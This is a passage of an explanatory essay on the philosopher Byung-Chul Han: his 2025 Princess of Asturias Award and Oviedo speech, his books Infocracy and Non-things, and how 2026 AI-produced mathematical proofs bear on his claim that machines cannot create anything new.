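The award behind this quarrel is Han's best-known honour. He had already received the Prix Bristol des Lumières in France and the Salzburg State Prize for Future Research in Austria. The Princess of Asturias Foundation's announcement dates both to 2016 but does not explain why he received them. It gets other dates wrong, so 2016 is likely but not certain.

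The Princess of Asturias Awards are eight annual Spanish prizes in fields from sport to scientific research. Antonio Lucas, a columnist for the newspaper El Mundo, proposed Han for the 2025 prize in Communication and Humanities, which had 47 candidates of 16 nationalities. The winner receives a sculpture by Joan Miró and 50,000 euros, or about $57,000, according to Newsday (2025).

The jury met in Oviedo and gave its reasons on 7 May 2025. In the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Byung-Chul Han 2025 Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities* (2025), it honours Han "for his brilliance in interpreting the challenges of technological society". It praises his ability to communicate new ideas precisely and directly, his use of Eastern and Western traditions, and his appeal to readers of different generations. It also calls his analysis "extremely fruitful" but doesn't say which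 of his claims it thinks are true. The statutes allow the prize to go to work in social communication as well as the humanities, so a jury could reasonably choose Han without taking a side in the dispute over his rigour.

Han travelled to Asturias for the awards week in October and, according to the Princess of Asturias Foundation, gave a press conference. The foundation also arranged two events in the nearby city of Gijón. One, *Long Live Philosophy*, was for invited pupils and teachers whose schools had spent the autumn on his work. The other, *Meeting with the public*, was a talk at the Jovellanos Theatre with the philosopher Javier Gil as moderator and the pianist Marta Espinós taking part.

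On the morning of the ceremony, he gave El País an interview in his hotel room. According to Briefly's summary of the interview, *Byung-Chul Han, philosopher*, he let the reporters take notes by hand but not record his voice. He told them that thinking needs manual work and that he felt honoured to follow earlier German winners such as Günter Grass and Jürgen Habermas.

### The speech in Oviedo

Han spoke in German at the Campoamor Theatre on 24 October 2025. He compared himself to Socrates' gadfly, and said at the end that the people he had irritated had given him a prize instead of condemning him to death. Early in the speech he repeated the thesis of *The Burnout Society* that the unlimited freedom neoliberalism offers is an illusion. The Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* quotes his description of a life of endless choice: "The world resembles a gigantic warehouse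 where everything becomes consumable."

The warehouse probably comes from Heidegger, who argued in the 1950s that modern technology makes everything, including people, appear as *Bestand*, German for stock ready for use. Butierrez traces the influence on Han of both this criticism of technology and *Being and Time*.

According to La Nación, Han then said that he had nothing against smartphones and that they would cause no trouble if we used them as instruments. The trouble, he said, is that the phone uses us, and we have become its products. This fits poorly with Heidegger, who denied that technology is ever merely an instrument, however sensibly people handle it. Han was also gentler in Oviedo than in his books. Kyle Chayka's New Yorker article, which a blogger copied as *the internets new favorite philosopher* (2025), quotes a line from *Non-things* that leaves no room for sensible use: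 "The smartphone is a mobile labour camp in which we voluntarily intern ourselves."

Han said that he was not against artificial intelligence and that it could be very useful for good and humane ends, but he warned that people ran an enormous risk of becoming slaves of their own creation. He added that AI can be used to manage, control and manipulate people. He therefore argued that politics should control and regulate technology "in a sovereign way" instead of simply keeping up with it.

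Han treated two different dangers as one here. In the first, a government controls AI and uses it to manipulate voters, who need protection from the government. Rules about who may use AI, and for what, would help with this. They would do little about the second danger, in which people become slaves of their own creation. The government has then lost control too, so someone has to be able to stop or change the system.

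### How information crowds out argument

Han had set out the political half of this worry in *Infocracy* (2021). The title is his name for a form of rule in which the processing of information by algorithms shapes social and political life. He starts from Habermas, who described how the readers of 18th-century books and journals formed a public that tested opinions by arguing about them.

When a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, a shopkeeper might write to the local paper that she will lose customers. A cyclist might answer with sales figures from another town, and a week later the shopkeeper might reply that those shops had a car park behind them. They may never agree, but each has had to respond to what the other said.

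Han argues that speed is the first thing to undermine this kind of exchange. He told ArtReview that information "lives off the excitement of surprise", so it loses its value quickly and nobody can linger over it. A video of an ambulance stuck at a barrier spreads through the town in an afternoon. By the time someone shows that it was filmed elsewhere, people are looking at something else. Emotion then gains an advantage over argument, because an angry message spreads faster than a table of sales figures.

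Next, the public splits into separate audiences. Campaigners can send one message to drivers and another to parents, and since neither group sees the other's message, nobody can reply to it. Finally, people's opinions become part of their identity. Someone known for opposing the closure can no longer concede a point about car parks without seeming to desert their own side, so they stop listening.

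Han calls the belief that data can replace discussion "dataism". A council that held this belief might skip a debate and instead buy data on where people walk, park and shop, then calculate which plan suits them. In an El País report from Barcelona, which IBW21 reposted, Han said that big data "has made thought superfluous" and that algorithms control people without their noticing. He gave China's use of face recognition as an example.

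The loss of listening is the most original part of this account. The American activist Eli Pariser had blamed "filter bubbles", the personalised feeds that show people only what they already like. Han thinks the feeds matter less than the inability to listen, which would persist even if everyone saw the same news. Some evidence supports him. In 2017 the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the other political camp. After a month the Republicans had become more conservative, and the Democrats had hardly moved. Neither group became more open to the other side, though reading retweets for a month is very different from having a conversation.

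Han's account of history is weaker. The philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out in 1990 that the reading public Habermas described largely shut out women and workers, and many pamphlets of its time were as vicious as anything online. If public debate was never as reasonable as Han suggests, digital media may have done less damage than he thinks.

*Infocracy* also creates a problem for Han's claim in *The Burnout Society* that the division of the world into friends and enemies belongs to the past. John Picchione disputes that claim in *Byung-Chul Han* (2023), and Han came close to conceding the point in Oviedo when he complained that we now declare anyone with a different opinion an enemy.

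### Why Han thinks machines cannot think

*Non-things* also came out in German in 2021. In it, Han describes how information, which he calls "non-things", is replacing lasting objects. He told ArtReview that the same chair and table steady a life because they are there every day. A smartphone, by contrast, watches its owner, and he calls it an "informant". He also said that "perception, reduced to information, numbs us to moods and atmospheres".

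In the book's chapter on artificial intelligence, Han returns to the subject of his dissertation. From Heidegger's idea that mood comes before reasoning, he infers that thinking begins with being moved. He writes that artificial intelligence cannot think because it cannot get goose bumps, a subject that had already interested him in *Heideggers Herz*. A machine starts from the data it is given and can sort them quickly, but nothing in them matters to it.

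He adds an argument from Hegel about understanding. Suppose a program finds that umbrella sales and road accidents rise on the same days. This is a correlation, which Han regards as the lowest form of knowledge. Someone who understands the pattern has the idea of rain, which explains why both rise together. Han thinks that machines never reach that idea, so they do not comprehend their own results.

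His last argument is that a machine learns from the past, and the future it calculates continues that past. Han believes thinking interrupts what was going on and brings something different into the world. He likes to say that the thinker has to play the idiot, someone who leaves the paths that intelligent people follow. He considers a machine too intelligent for this because it only chooses among existing options.

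The step from mood to thinking is hard to check. If Heidegger is right that people are never without a mood, nobody has ever had a thought without one, but the same is true of a heartbeat, and few would conclude that a heartbeat is part of thinking. Human experience cannot show whether mood makes thought possible or merely goes along with it. To find out, we would need something that can do the tasks we use thinking for but has no moods, and a machine is the obvious candidate.

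The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier drawn a prediction from Heidegger's ideas that engineers could test. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a machine without a body or concerns of its own would be unable to tell what is relevant in an open-ended situation. The programs of the time did fail in this way, but current language models can usually find the important sentence in a long and messy document, so his prediction has lost much of its force. Han's claim about goose bumps is harder to refute, but only because it doesn't predict any particular failure.

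### What the proofs of 2026 show

Han's one forecast in the chapter is that machines will produce nothing new. He also holds that they feel and understand nothing. The two claims need separate tests, since a machine might invent things without feeling anything.

Mathematics is a good test of the first, because a proof is either valid or not and experts can recognise an unfamiliar method. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions to the AI proof, which she says "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

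A code is a way of writing out an answer with so much built-in repetition that a few spot checks will expose a mistake. Moshkovitz said the machine's new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" researchers already knew, and called it "alien craziness". She still suspected a proof with a more natural code might exist.

In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right classical source of answers. In another result from the same release, the AI proved that it could, which Aaronson describes as the opposite of what most researchers expected. A system that could only extend past views would have been more likely to try to prove the answer they expected.

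Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day in November. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s, and the two proofs give different bounds.

If Han's defenders dismissed the machine's code because it merely recombined ideas from human papers, they would also have to dismiss most published mathematics, which recombines known ideas too. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, makes fun of this objection. He writes that AI only combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well, and then admits that he is kidding.

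They could argue more plausibly that people chose the questions. Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and other researchers spent two decades showing why it mattered. People were also still working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Moshkovitz imagines a future that is "heavenly" for people with vision, because AI could check and carry out their ideas. The 2026 proofs don't show that a machine can find a question worth asking. But Han made a much broader claim, that machines cannot bring anything new into the world, and the new code is a counterexample to it.

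The proofs also undermine his argument from Hegel. A correlation means that two things tend to occur together, while a proof shows that a conclusion has to follow. Han's description suits the programs that recommended films and sorted news feeds when he wrote the book, but not a system that proves theorems.

His second claim is more defensible, at least as far as feeling is concerned. A proof is equally valid whatever its author felt, and even if its author cannot feel. Aaronson wonders which emotions Moshkovitz felt on seeing a machine fulfil the central aim of her career, and answers "probably all of them". The conjecture mattered to her in the sense that interests Heidegger. We cannot learn whether it mattered to the machine from this proof or from any number of others.

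Understanding is a more mixed case, because the word can mean a felt grasp of something or the ability to explain and use it. Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable, with irrelevant citations and steps that made no sense to her. She asked Astra, an AI model, what one of the main constructions achieved, and Astra put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper. A teacher checking whether a student understood a proof would ask for much the same thing. Han could reply that a writer who cared about readers would never have produced such a paper. That complaint is fair for this paper, but Gasarch mentions that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked another model, Claude, for a better-written version and got one.

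Han can keep his conclusion by defining thinking to include mood, so that machines without moods do not think, whatever they prove. Whether anything matters to them would still be a serious question, but he could no longer cite a lack of new ideas as evidence that nothing does.

### Who is supposed to control technology?

Han's political demand in Oviedo does not depend on any of this, since a machine that feels nothing can still do harm. But the demand is very general. The presidents of both chambers of the Spanish parliament were in the audience, yet in the speech as La Nación reports it, he does not propose a specific law, such as a licence, a ban or a tax, or name an institution to enforce one.

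He had been more specific in Barcelona, where he said that "the ebook is made to be read, not so I can be read". A legislator could turn that into law, for example by banning the use of e-readers to send back data on what their owners read and where they stop.

If citizens can no longer reason together, as *Infocracy* argues, it isn't clear where a government would find the support to stand up to large technology companies. Han's answer in Oviedo was moral. He cited Alexis de Tocqueville, the 19th-century French writer on American democracy, who held that elections and institutions depend on *moeurs*, the habits and virtues of citizens. Han included trust, responsibility and friendship among these, and said that no social bond is stronger than respect.

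He has since written a book on the subject, *Sin respeto* ("Without Respect"), which Ediciones Paidós (2026) lists for publication in Spanish on 23 September 2026. According to the publisher, Han argues that a society which ranks people by merit produces losers who hate themselves and despise others, and that social media replace respect with attention. He proposes a "politics of friendship" based on distance and mutual recognition. In *El respeto, el antídoto de Byung-Chul Han ante tanta desvergüenza*, Tomàs (2026) picks out attention and courtesy as Han's remedies. Academics have taken up the same concern. For example, Saavedra Pérez (2025) uses Han's philosophy in *Inteligencia Artificial y erosión de los vínculos comunitarios* to examine how AI affects the ties within communities.

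Courtesy may well make people more willing to listen, and Han has a good argument for practising it before one feels it. He told ArtReview that outward gestures can change a person's inner state, as Pascal thought going to mass could restore lost faith. But manners change slowly, and they govern how citizens treat one another. They would not stop a company from recording what its customers read. That requires the kind of law that Han left out of his speech.
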